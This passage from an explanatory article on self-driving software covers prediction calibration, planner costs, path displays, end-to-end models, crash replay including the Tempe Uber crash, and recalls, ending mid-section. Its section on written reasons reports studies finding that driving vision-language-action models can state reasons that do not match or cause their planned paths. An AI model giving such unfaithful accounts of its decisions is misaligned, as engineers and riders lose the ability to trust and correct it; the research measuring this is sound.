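Averages can also hide errors in the scenes that matter most. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) concludes that current systems often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or interactive ones. Marvi and colleagues point out that Argoverse 2 consists mostly of driving straight along a lane. A low average error on it is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts left turns across traffic well. An engineer who cares about those turns needs a separate reliability diagram for them.

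Some miscalibration is easy to correct. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that use a separate set of recordings to adjust a trained model's outputs without changing the model. If events forecast at 10% happen 17.5% of the time, such a method raises those forecasts accordingly. The display has to use the adjusted probabilities too, or it won't match what the planner receives.

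### Whether better scores mean better driving

All of these scores are open-loop, meaning the forecast has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car acts on the forecasts, and engineers measure how it drives. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, compared the two kinds of test on 50 interactive scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They paired each predictor with two planners. One used only the most likely mode. The other made separate plans for different modes but started them all the same way, so it could delay choosing between them. At the junction, such a planner could slow gently at first and brake hard only if the oncoming car began to turn.

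| Predictor | minFDE on recorded data | Collisions, planner using the likeliest mode | Collisions, planner using several modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future, for comparison | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.15 m | 10% | 4% |
| AutoBot | 1.27 m | 14% | 8% |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 1.40 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 3.20 m | 14% | 4% |

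With either planner, the most accurate predictor did not lead to the fewest collisions. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, yet it led to fewer collisions when paired with the planner that used several modes. The test had only 50 scenes, so the difference between collision rates of 8% and 2% is three collisions. The planner that used several modes did better throughout, even when both planners knew the true future, so much of its advantage must come from something other than the extra modes.

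Large differences in prediction accuracy still affected the driving score. The planner that used several modes scored 0.75 with a simple predictor that ignored the road layout, 0.79 to 0.85 with the trained predictors, and 0.88 with the true future, on an overall scale from 0 to 1.

Stable predictions also mattered, particularly for the planner that used only the most likely mode. That planner scored worst with the two AutoBot predictors, whose predictions shifted most between time steps. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that when two modes have similar probabilities, their order may keep changing. A display that draws only the most likely mode would have the same problem. Its line could jump from one branch of the junction to the other even though the prediction had barely changed.

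Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found a closer link between the two kinds of score. They trained models of one design at increasing sizes on about 447,000 hours of driving, then adapted them to drive in simulation. Forecasting errors and driving failures both fell as training compute grew. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed this link because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once. That explains only part of the disagreement, since MTR and MTR-Mini share a design and differ mainly in size. The much smaller number of test scenes may explain some of the rest.

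The choice of score also matters. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the ego vehicle's own planned path rather than in forecasts of other road users. Across seven systems, distance from a human driver's path correlated only weakly with driving performance, and the link could easily have been chance (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect match). Across eight systems, a score that combined collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90. These samples are small, but distance has a similar weakness as a score for forecasts of other cars. A 2 m error in the oncoming car's predicted right turn doesn't affect the ego vehicle, while the same error in a predicted left turn can change whether the two cars' paths meet.

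## How the planned path is drawn, and whether the display explains it

In the oncoming-car scene, the left turn across the ego vehicle's path has a probability of only 0.10, yet it can determine what the ego vehicle does. Planners commonly generate several candidate trajectories, work out a cost for each, and choose the cheapest. A simple cost adds three penalties:

J(a) = P(a) + C(a) + Σₖ pₖ H(a, k)

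Here a is a candidate, P is the penalty for lost progress, and C is the penalty for discomfort, such as hard braking. In the last term, which covers collisions, H(a, k) measures how badly candidate a would turn out if the other driver followed mode k, and pₖ is the probability of that mode.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can keep its speed, slow down or stop. Only the left turn could lead to a collision, so the other modes add nothing to the penalty. If H for the left turn is 100 when the ego vehicle keeps its speed, 10 when it slows and 0 when it stops, multiplying each value by 0.10 gives the collision penalties in this table.

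| Candidate | Lost progress | Discomfort | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stop | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

Slowing has the lowest total, 5. If p is the probability of the left turn, the totals are 100p for keeping speed, 4 + 10p for slowing and 12 for stopping. Keeping speed therefore has the lowest total when p is below about 0.044, and stopping has the lowest when p is above 0.80. A fall in p from 0.10 to 0.04 would be hard to notice on a display, but the car would keep its speed instead of slowing.

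The car's choice also depends on the weights. If developers tripled the penalty for lost progress, the total penalty for slowing would be 11 and the car would keep its speed. No sensor can measure the right weight. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) argues that it is very hard to write code that weighs driving through a puddle against the risk of using the oncoming lane to avoid it.

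Neural networks can take over both jobs. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) describes a model that outputs six candidate trajectories of 64 steps each from a single camera. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), one part of a network generates candidates and another scores them, with separate sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer could display those sub-scores in a table like the one above, but they are the network's estimates, so a good safety score may be wrong.

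### What a ribbon on the road leaves out

Displays for riders and drivers usually draw the chosen trajectory as a ribbon on the road ahead. All three candidate trajectories in this scene follow the same lane, so their ribbons differ at most in length. A ribbon covering the next four seconds is 40 m long if the car keeps its speed, 28 m if it slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, and 24 m if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared to stop at a line 25 m ahead.

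The ribbons for slowing and stopping differ by only 4 m, although only the slowing car will drive through the junction. A 28 m ribbon would also fit a car travelling at a steady 7 m/s. If the designer gives every ribbon the same length, the ribbons don't show speed. Marks at one-second intervals would show it, because they get closer together where the car slows.

The ribbon showing the planned path leaves out the paths the planner rejected and the reason for its choice. Highlighting an oncoming car would help riders see why their own car is slowing, but the designer needs a rule for what to highlight.

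*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving models, defines something in the scene as active if removing it would change what the ego vehicle is doing. A pedestrian waiting beside a crossing is dormant, because the pedestrian doesn't affect the car yet but would after stepping out. A car parked on the far side of the road is a distractor. The oncoming car is active by this definition, since without it the best-scoring candidate would be to keep speed.

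Engineers' displays add information that the ribbon leaves out. A plot of planned speed against time shows the slowing car's speed dropping from 10 to 4 metres per second in four seconds. A line or translucent wall across the lane marks a planned stop, and the display can show beside it the reason for stopping that Autoware publishes.

A plot of distance against time also shows why one candidate is safer than another. Suppose the other car, if it turned left, would block a point 30 m ahead from 2.5 to 4 seconds from now. The ego vehicle would reach that point in 3 seconds at its present speed, or in about 4.6 seconds if it slowed. Slowing avoids the collision by only about 0.6 seconds, which is a reason to leave a small collision penalty in the table.

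The cost table helps the engineer find the cause of a needless stop. If the collision penalty for driving on is huge, the engineer should check the prediction. If the collision penalties look reasonable, the weights are more likely to be wrong.

### Planned path and actual motion

The car drives very little of any one plan. If the planner runs ten times a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1 m of its 40 m ribbon before a new ribbon replaces it. The controller may also fail to follow the plan exactly, for instance on a wet road. Engineers can plot planned and measured speed together to distinguish planning faults from control faults. If the planned speed falls and the measured speed doesn't, the planner worked correctly and the fault is in the controller or the brakes.

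Another system may also overrule the plan. Waymo uses a separate validation layer to check every trajectory its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and to block any that risk a collision. Waymo doesn't specify in its descriptions of the system whether the rider's screen draws the path before or after this check. If the screen draws the path before the check, the ribbon could lead straight through a junction while the car brakes.

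Frequent replanning can make the ribbon flicker. When p is near 0.044, the planner gives keeping speed and slowing almost the same penalty. At p = 0.04 the penalties are 4.0 for keeping speed and 4.4 for slowing, so the car keeps its speed. At p = 0.05 they are 5.0 and 4.5, so it slows. If the prediction fluctuates between these values, the ribbon grows and shrinks several times a second.

Developers can reduce this by adding a penalty for changing the plan. With a penalty of 1, a car that had begun to slow would keep slowing until p fell below 0.033, and a car that was keeping its speed would hold it until p rose above 0.056. The penalty also makes the car respond slightly later when the situation really changes.

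Smoothing only the drawing is riskier. If one plan passes a parked van on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average runs through the van. Smoothing would also hide an unstable planner from the engineer, much as good tracking can hide an unstable detector.

### Where an end-to-end model's boxes and lines come from

An end-to-end model first converts sensor data into features, which are learned lists of numbers like Waymo's embeddings. Small networks called output heads then convert the features into results. One head may output boxes, another the predicted trajectories and another the planned path. In *DriveMamba* (2026), a head usually has only two layers of artificial neurons and takes its input from a much larger network. Developers can therefore display boxes, trajectories and a path from an end-to-end model, but the path may not depend on the boxes.

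In a system such as Autoware, the displayed objects explain the planned path because the planner uses the same object list. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from that list, the planner has no pedestrian to stop for. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs its detection, prediction and planning heads side by side, and no head receives another's output. The planning head uses shared features that describe the scene from above, so the boxes drawn on the display are not part of its input. Engineers can switch off the other heads to make the system faster, and it still plans a path.

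*OccVLA* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for occupancy. The model can output an occupancy picture for people to inspect, but can skip that step when driving.

The displayed detections can be informative even if they are a by-product. Training the detection head adjusts features that the planning head also uses, so a pedestrian missing from the display may be missing from those features too. But the detection head may also miss a pedestrian whom the features represent, and the car might then stop for someone the display doesn't show. It is more dangerous if the display shows a pedestrian but the planning head doesn't use that information.

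Many designs lie between Autoware and *PARA-Drive*. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), the features of individual detected objects feed a component that jointly plans the path and predicts other vehicles' movements. Erasing an object's features would remove it from the planner's input, but erasing only its drawn box would not affect the plan. The path may also depend on some results more than others. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), engineers can remove certain modules from such systems without making the driving worse.

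Companies have disclosed only part of how their systems are connected. At Waymo, both the objects and the learned embeddings feed the component that generates trajectories. Tsui lists driving actions and predictions for other road users as two outputs of that component, so the path may not depend on the predictions. Waymo hasn't said how strongly the path depends on the objects or the predictions. Waymo also uses the objects for safety checks while the car is driving, so detecting a pedestrian could make the car stop even if the generated trajectory didn't account for that person.

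Tesla used to present its screen as a direct view of the car's understanding. In the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk said that people could look at the screen and "see if the car knows what's going on". His development version showed far more debugging information. Version 9 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta had a more detailed view, which InsideEVs said let people see what the vehicle "sees".

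That description fits Tesla's current system less well. Elluswamy says the car no longer drives by explicitly detecting vehicles and road boundaries. The network's essential output is the next steering and acceleration command. He calls everything else "auxiliary", including the objects, occupancy and traffic lights that engineers can prompt the network to output. A ribbon showing several seconds of driving would therefore have to come from an additional output or a separate calculation. Elluswamy doesn't explain in his talk where the car's screen gets its data.

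Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has disclosed even less. Its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of what it does, so outsiders can't tell whether it provides input to the main network or can override that network's planned path.

### Testing whether the path depends on the drawing

An engineer can test whether the planner uses an intermediate result by changing that result and checking whether the path changes. In the oncoming-car scene, the engineer would run the planner normally, then raise the probability of the left turn from 0.10 to 0.90 without altering the camera images. The planner's penalties would now be 90 for keeping speed, 13 for slowing and 12 for stopping, so the car should stop. If the path stays the same, the planner probably isn't using the displayed prediction. As a control, the engineer can make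 an equally large change to the prediction for a car driving away behind the ego vehicle, which should not affect the path.

When output heads run in parallel, changing the prediction head's output can't affect the path, so an engineer has to change the features the heads share. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this and tests it on three research models that use vehicle positions instead of camera images.

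The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to extract another vehicle's future position from a model's features. A trained probe also indicates how the features would change if that vehicle were heading somewhere else. The researchers changed the features in this way, for example as if the vehicle were heading into the self-driving car's path, and used a second probe to check whether the car's plan changed. In other scenes, they changed the features to correct a wrong prediction.

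The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained to imitate drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error in simulation, and 40 of 64 for one that predicts the trajectories of several vehicles. Predictions therefore influence planning in these models. The remaining cases are harder to interpret because a plan that is already safe may not need to change. The probes also sorted positions into a coarse 8-by-8 grid, and a change in a probe's output is only indirect evidence of how the car would drive.

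### Heat maps of attention

Some displays tint the camera image to show where a neural network directs its attention. Attention is a calculation that combines information from different parts of the input, giving each part a weight. In simplified form, the result is

z = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on part i and vᵢ is the information taken from it. The heat map usually shows only the weights. Suppose a pedestrian has a weight of 0.6 and a lane marking 0.2, but the values taken from them are 0.1 and 1.0. The pedestrian contributes 0.06 and the lane marking 0.20, so the brightest area on the map is not the one that contributes most.

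The model in *BADAS-3.0* illustrates two further problems with heat maps. Its trajectory head uses 2,048 pieces of image information and 20 pieces about the car's own past motion, and a heat map over the image cannot show those 20. Even if most of the attention went to them, a display that rescaled its colours would still show a vivid pattern on the street. The image pieces have also passed through a large network that can mix information between them, so a bright patch may reflect information from elsewhere in the image.

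Covering the bright area and checking whether the path changes is a better test than looking at the map. The engineer should compare the result with the effect of covering a dull area of the same size.

Even a correct highlight may come too late. Jeon and colleagues used their probes to make heat maps of where the model represents other vehicles, rather than where it directs attention. In scenes that ended in a collision, the imitation-trained model's signal was weak and spread out until the final second, when it became concentrated near the ego vehicle. A still image from that second would suggest that the model had represented the danger well, although there was no longer time to avoid it.

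### Written reasons

A written sentence could explain decisions that boxes and ribbons can't. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. Its language model can prompt the car to choose another route or turn around. On a display without text, the car would seem to turn back from an open road. Tsui lists written rationales among the language model's outputs, but Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the path depends on them.

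Several newer models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and write a reason before they output a driving path. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) presents the explanations from its Alpamayo model as a tool for transparency and safety auditing. But the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a model's reasons can be coherent and still have no causal link to its driving decision, so writing the reason first doesn't prove that it led to the path.

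Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons a model writes affect the path it plans. They edited the reasons that four models had written, left the camera images unchanged, and measured how far the path moved. For example, they changed a reason for nudging left around a stopped truck into a reason for nudging right. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

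The table gives results for three models on the same real driving events. The percentages show how far the path moved on average, relative to how far it moved when the cameras were blank. The last column includes only scenes in which the original text specified left or right.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text rewritten | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
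| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the decision stated in its text, but deleting the text had a larger effect than rewriting that decision. The text and the path probably agree mainly because both depend on the same camera images. Someone who saw the text match the car's movement on every turn would easily overestimate how much the text affected the path.

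The content of the text influenced Alpamayo-1.5 more, yet its path went in the direction stated in the text in fewer than half the scenes. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so a slight nudge to the right on a road that bends left might count as a mismatch. This could explain some of the mismatches, but AutoVLA did well on the same measure.

A weak response to false text can be good. If the text describes an empty crossing but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. In that case, the text isn't what makes the car brake, so a display shouldn't present it as the cause.

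Manalu and colleagues also erased the object cited in a model's stated reason from the camera images. Encouragingly, the models' new text consistently left out the missing object. But the path didn't always match the new text, so a stated reason can describe the street correctly and still misdescribe what the car plans to do. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right past a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

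Chembu and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. They asked 13 models questions about causes in real traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Among the driving models, those that answered better did not tend to predict better paths in these altered scenes, though a comparison of so few models could miss a modest link.

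Training on written reasons may still improve driving. *Training Cars to Reason* reports that Alpamayo-R1 came too close to other vehicles in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained without the reasoning data. The difference is only about 5 scenarios (8 against 13), so it could be chance. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that a particular sentence explains a particular manoeuvre. The article also describes training Alpamayo-R1 to match its actions to its reasons. Manalu and colleagues tested a version without reinforcement learning, which might have weakened the match, but Alpamayo-1.5, which had reinforcement learning, was no better at going in the stated direction.

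The explanation and the path may also be computed at different times. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes a model that stores the results of its slower reasoning and reuses them while it updates the path. This cuts each update from 117 to 37 milliseconds with little effect on planning quality, but a sentence on the screen could describe a slightly earlier scene. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can reason in words when a situation calls for it and otherwise output the controls directly, because constant reasoning would take too long. If an engineer asks for a reason after one of those direct responses, the answer comes from a later calculation that played no part in the manoeuvre.

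Developers are trying to tie the text explanations more closely to the driving. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier explanations for not being based on the driving system's intermediate results, such as its detections. Using those results should make the text less likely to mention a pedestrian the system hasn't detected. But if the detections are a by-product that the planner doesn't rely on, text that matches them may still miss the cause of the car's action.

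*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for faithful reasons as well as accurate paths. The researchers trained the model on American driving and tested it on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany. They used Google's Gemini model to judge whether the reasons were faithful, so it would also be useful to check whether editing the text changes the path.

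### Making the decision depend on the displayed reason

Another approach is to build a planner that can act only on the reasons it displays. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built this way, CW-Net, which MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed. Nature published the work in September 2026, as MIT News reported. The planner generates candidate trajectories, scores them and picks the one with the highest score. CW-Net makes this choice depend on a set of concepts with readable names, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist", and displays the ones that are active.

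*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and its operator assumed that the cone was the reason. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle. No such vehicle was there, but the display correctly explained the planner's decision, which is what an engineer looking for the fault needs.

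The readable concepts reduced driving performance by less than 1% on the team's benchmarks. But developers choose the concepts in advance, and the number behind a label may contain information that the label doesn't suggest. The road tests used an early experimental planner with known weaknesses, so they don't show how often such faults occur in a commercial car.

In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped correctly, but CW-Net's display showed that the planner wasn't basing its decision on the cyclist. The safety driver noticed and became more careful around cyclists. Later analysis confirmed that a backup safety system had applied the brakes. A display with only a box around the cyclist and a ribbon ending behind it would have looked the same whether the planner or the backup system had stopped the car.

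## Finding the cause of a failure by replaying a drive

A near miss happens too quickly for anyone in the car to work out what caused it. Test cars therefore record their sensor data and software outputs, and engineers play the drive back later (log replay), pausing to see what the software had detected, predicted and planned. They work backwards from the bad manoeuvre to the output that caused it, then check their conclusion by running changed software on the recorded scene (resimulation).

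Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing example has just come out from behind a parked van, and both the pedestrian and the car are 3 seconds from the point where their paths meet. The car fails to slow down, so the safety driver has to brake.

### Finding the moment and lining up the data

The safety driver might mark the event on a tablet, or a program might find it by searching the recording for hard braking. The mark comes after the mistake, so the engineer starts the replay several seconds earlier, ideally before the pedestrian came into view. A large fleet can produce more events than engineers have time to study, so they first triage the events by importance and by the part of the software that probably caused them.

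The recording consists of separate streams, such as camera images, detections and plans, which the engineer has to line up in time. This is difficult because each detection has two times: when the sensors took the measurement, and when the software finished computing the result. Suppose the sensors measure a pedestrian at 5.0 seconds and the detection is ready at 5.2. A plan made at 5.1 seconds couldn't have taken the pedestrian into account. But a replay that sorts everything by measurement time would already show the pedestrian at 5.1 seconds, so the planner would seem to have had the detection and not used it.

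Measurement time is the right choice for checking a box against the camera image, but to judge what the planner did at a given moment, the engineer needs to see only the data that had reached the planner by then.

The streams also have to share one coordinate system, so the display uses the car's estimate of its own position to place detections on the map. If parked cars and traffic lights all slide across the map together, that estimate is probably wrong and the tracker may be working correctly.

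### Working back to the first wrong output

The engineer now compares each output with the input that produced it. The car's measured speed matched its planned speed, so the controller worked. The planner followed the crossing rule, but it used a prediction in which the pedestrian moved far too slowly. That prediction relied on the pedestrian's track, which gave a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

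The raw detections moved 42 cm in the 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, which gives the correct speed of 1.4 metres per second. The first wrong output was therefore the speed in the track, although the first error anyone noticed was the car's failure to slow down.

This still doesn't settle the root cause. Suppose the tracker starts every new track at zero speed and adjusts it gradually. Its developers had a good reason for this, since a 15 cm error in one position would change a speed measured over 0.3 seconds by 0.5 metres per second. They could make the tracker adjust faster or make the planner more cautious about very new tracks. Either change might prevent this failure, and the better one is the one that causes fewer problems elsewhere.

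The earliest error in a recording may be harmless. For example, the detector might briefly mistake a tree across the road for a pedestrian without affecting the car. To find out which error caused the failure, the engineer has to change something and run the scene again.

### Changing one thing and running the scene again

A simple test is to change the speed in the recorded track from 0.5 to 1.4 and rerun only the prediction and planning software. If the car now stops, the wrong speed was enough to explain the failure. If it still drives on, there is another fault.

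The engineer then changes the tracker's code and reruns everything from the recorded sensor data. The change can fail even if the diagnosis was right, because the new code may not correct the speed quickly enough or may make other tracks worse.

Resimulation becomes less reliable as the new drive departs from the recorded one. After one second of braking at 5 metres per second squared, the simulated car is 2.5 m behind the real one, so the recorded images show the street from the wrong place. The recorded pedestrian also keeps walking as before, though a real person might react to the braking. Resimulation is therefore better evidence of when the car would have started to brake than of what would have happened next.

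Replacing a recorded value is a useful test only if the planner uses that value, which an end-to-end model may not.

### The viewers engineers use

Uber's self-driving engineers replayed drives in a web browser. According to Chen, this let an engineer report an incident by sending a link. The 2017 platform drew each set of data, such as the road surface, lidar points or trajectories, as a separate layer. A typical clip combined 60 to 100 layers and ran at 30 to 50 frames a second.

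Uber released a redesigned version in 2019 for other companies to use. Its data format, XVIZ, stores each stream as a series of timed updates and records how the streams' coordinates relate. A viewer can jump to any moment and reconstruct the scene. The format also links updates about the same object across streams, so an engineer can inspect a pedestrian's box, speed and predicted path together. A companion toolkit, streetscape.gl, has ready-made parts for building a viewer, such as a 3D scene, charts and playback controls, and matches times and coordinates automatically.

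Cruise, then a self-driving car company in San Francisco, also released its internal viewer, Webviz, as open-source software. The announcement, *Webviz*, explains that engineers can drag a recorded ROS file into the browser and arrange several views of the same data in one window. They can save the arrangement and send it to colleagues, who then see the same plots. Cruise used Webviz for both road drives and simulations.

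Foxglove, a commercial viewer, began as a copy of Webviz's code, and many of its developers came from Cruise. It adds a central store of recordings, where engineers can find an event and stream it straight into the viewer. Alternatives include RViz, the long-established desktop viewer for ROS, and Rerun, a newer open-source tool. Rerun can store several timestamps for the same item, which helps engineers distinguish when a measurement was taken from when its result was ready.

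These viewers make it much quicker to find a suspicious output, but establishing that the output caused the manoeuvre still requires a rerun.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Uber gave a playback of the car's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators used it to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is the basis for the table below. In the table, "Other" is the software's class for unknown objects.

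| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Movement history in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None, first detection |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Since 4.2 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane | None after each switch |
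| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Since 2.6 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way | None |

An investigator would start at the bottom of the table and work up. The car slowed from about 45 to 39 miles per hour before impact. The NTSB found that it had begun slowing for a right turn on its planned route, although on a speed plot this could look like a late reaction to the pedestrian.

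The planner detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. Removing this delay could have made the crash less severe, but the car could not have stopped in time. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres, and the car was only about 22 metres from the point of impact at detection. The last chance to stop within the limits came about 2.2 seconds before impact, so the engineer has to look further back in the recording.

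The software detected an object in plenty of time but predicted its movement wrongly. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's path, so the planner didn't respond.

One cause of the failure was that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. Those positions would have shown which way the woman was going. A single position doesn't show whether a person is moving, but two positions a second apart show that someone walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second has moved 1.4 m. At that speed, they will be another 3.5 m across in 2.5 seconds, which is roughly the width of a lane. The software had to start building a record of positions again after each change of class, and the class changed several times just between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

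The lost history was probably only part of the problem. The software classified the woman as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for someone to walk about 1.5 m sideways, yet the predicted path still ran along the left lane. The software assigned typical goals to each class, and it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also didn't assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it might have predicted a crossing from the woman's speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

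The flickering class would have been the easiest fault to see on a replay, but it did so much damage because the system was designed to discard the history and leave out the goal of crossing. Boxes and labels would not have shown either design choice. Uber later changed both, removed the one-second pause, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 m away. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

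This is good evidence that the new software would have handled this scene, but it doesn't show which repair made the difference, because the new version included other changes too. It also classified the woman correctly so early that the rerun was a poor test of what happens when the class keeps changing. To separate the faults, engineers would need to run the old software with one change at a time, such as keeping the history without changing the goals.

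Volvo, which made the car, tested a different change by simulating the scene with its factory-fitted emergency braking on. That system had switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo ran 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results may be optimistic, but they suggest that a backup system could have prevented the crash even with the prediction faults unrepaired.

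### What the operator could see

The operator in the driver's seat had no comparable view of the software's outputs. According to the NTSB, her tablet showed the route and the car's movement. She could also use it to mark something unusual outside, an odd action by the car, or a problem with the equipment inside. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and foot near the controls, and take over in an emergency.

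Until autumn 2017, another Uber employee did part of this work from the passenger seat, following the car's path on a laptop and noting anything of interest. Uber merged the two jobs after introducing the tablet, which it said had made marking events simple enough for one person. Using one employee per car also allowed Uber to run more test cars.

The operator looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before impact. Her final long glance began 6 seconds before the crash, just before the radar first detected the woman, and ended about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's record showed she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive.

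The car's record of the woman's position could have helped the operator only if it had triggered a warning in time. The software detected the emergency but didn't sound an alert until after the one-second pause, 0.2 seconds before impact. A full display of the three layers probably wouldn't have helped either. The operator would have had to look at it at the right moment and understand why a label was switching between "vehicle" and "other", when she could have seen the woman through the windscreen.

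The video alone would have been misleading about how visible the woman was. She appears in the forward recordings only about 2 seconds before impact. But when police returned to the road at the same time of night, an officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in from 637 feet (194 m) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. An engineer looking for a software fault and an agency explaining a death can therefore give different answers that are both correct.

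Replay might have helped more before the crash. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. Replaying those harmless encounters might have revealed the missing goal, if anyone had checked the predictions as well as the car's behaviour.

### Recalls that trace a failure to prediction

In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars because of a prediction fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, contains Waymo's account. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup, and another Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Nobody was hurt.

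In Tempe, the software never settled on what the object was. Waymo reports no such difficulty with the pickup, only that the software may have predicted its motion incorrectly. An engineer's display could have shown the box in the right place but with the wrong predicted path. Waymo did not report a cause in the filing's field for it. The software plausibly expected the pickup to travel roughly the way it pointed, as vehicles usually do, but this one did not. Two similar collisions within minutes suggest a repeatable fault in the software rather than a chance sensor error.

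In Las Vegas, a car operated by Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, met another car that was creeping out towards its lane. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the Zoox car expected the other car to keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The other car stopped, and they collided. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that its car used to plan its path.

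Expecting the other car to pull out was reasonable, but the system gave that outcome too high a probability, so the planner was unlikely to prepare for a stop. An engineer would need to see the probability as well as the predicted line to find this fault, and could use simulation to check whether it recurs. Two days after the collision, Zoox resumed driverless operations on slower roads, having established through simulation and other analysis that the fault arose only above 40 miles per hour. It identified the root cause the next day and had updated all its cars on public roads nine days after the crash.

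Other recalls involve failures at different stages. Zoox also found that a stationary or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then set off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Waymo, by contrast, reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars detected a possibly flooded lane on a fast road but might only slow down when they should have stopped.

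### When the fault and the repair are in different places

Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 shows why engineers shouldn't assume the fault lies in the behaviour they can see. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. An engineer replaying one such event would naturally suspect the detection of the lights or the rule about school buses.

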